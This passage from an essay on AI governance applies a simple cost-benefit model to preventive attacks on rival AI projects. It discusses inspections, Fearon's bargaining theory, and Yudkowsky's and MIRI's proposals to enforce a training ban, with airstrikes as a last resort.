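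Inspections could also make an attack more likely. Suppose a project is equally likely to be dangerous (*q* = 0.7) or harmless (*q* = 0). A rival that cannot tell which puts *q* at 0.35 and, with *s* at 0.5 and *K* at 20, does not attack. If inspectors find that the project is dangerous, the rival gains by attacking. In the earlier closing-window example, knowing whether the project was dangerous would have saved a harmless one from attack. The forum post about AI and war also warns that transparency can backfire in this way. Monitoring therefore works best with an agreement on what happens, such as a pause in training, if inspectors find that a project is dangerous.

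Fearon's theory suggests that such an agreement could also help a rising state avoid a preventive war. The state would give up part of its new strength, as European powers once did by letting rivals gain territory to match their own. The United States could share computing with China or limit the size of its own clusters. It would have to do so before it had a decisive lead, and shared chips could also strengthen China's armed forces.

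### Treaties that would allow air strikes

In a March 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, proposed a worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the participating governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

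The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since turned the idea into draft treaties. Its 2025 proposal would require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, ban the biggest training runs, and keep air strikes as a last resort.

Supporters can argue that states would ignore a ban that nobody enforces. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. A strike would also be less likely to look like ordinary aggression if most governments had agreed on the rules in advance.

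The proposal depends heavily on the size of the harm, *L*. With *L* at 100, *s* at 0.5 and *K* at 20, a strike is worthwhile when *q* exceeds 0.4. If a government believes superintelligence would kill everyone and therefore sets *L* at 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.004, and almost any suspicion would justify bombing. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon objects to reasoning from unlimited dangers. He writes that if one assumes AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all such work immediately, by force if necessary. He prefers to ask what even a very advanced AI could not do.

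Yudkowsky could correctly reply that uncomfortable conclusions do not make the danger go away. But a government acting on a very small *q* would often be wrong, and each mistaken strike could start a war. A state might also accuse a rival of cheating as a pretext for damaging its industry, and the review that MIRI's proposal requires after a strike would come too late to prevent that.

A treaty would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, which have the largest clusters and could each answer an air strike with nuclear weapons. It might make the threat of force more believable against a small state without nuclear weapons. That threat would become more useful if better methods allowed a few hundred chips to do dangerous work, but inspectors would then have to find clusters that fit in an office building.
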